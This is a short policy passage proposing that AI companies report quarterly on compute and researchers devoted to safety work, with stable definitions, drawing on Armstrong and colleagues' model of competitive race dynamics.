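In Armstrong and colleagues' model, danger rises when teams learn how capable their rivals are, which is a reason for companies to be careful about what they disclose. Rivals can infer much more about a company's capability from its total compute than from the number of people it has studying interpretability. A quarterly report could therefore give the share of research compute that went to safety projects not required for a launch, the number of full-time researchers on those projects, and how many of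 them the company had lent to other teams. The company would have to keep the same definitions from quarter to quarter. Otherwise it could count the monitoring of its current models as alignment research and report an increase while cutting the research it had originally counted.
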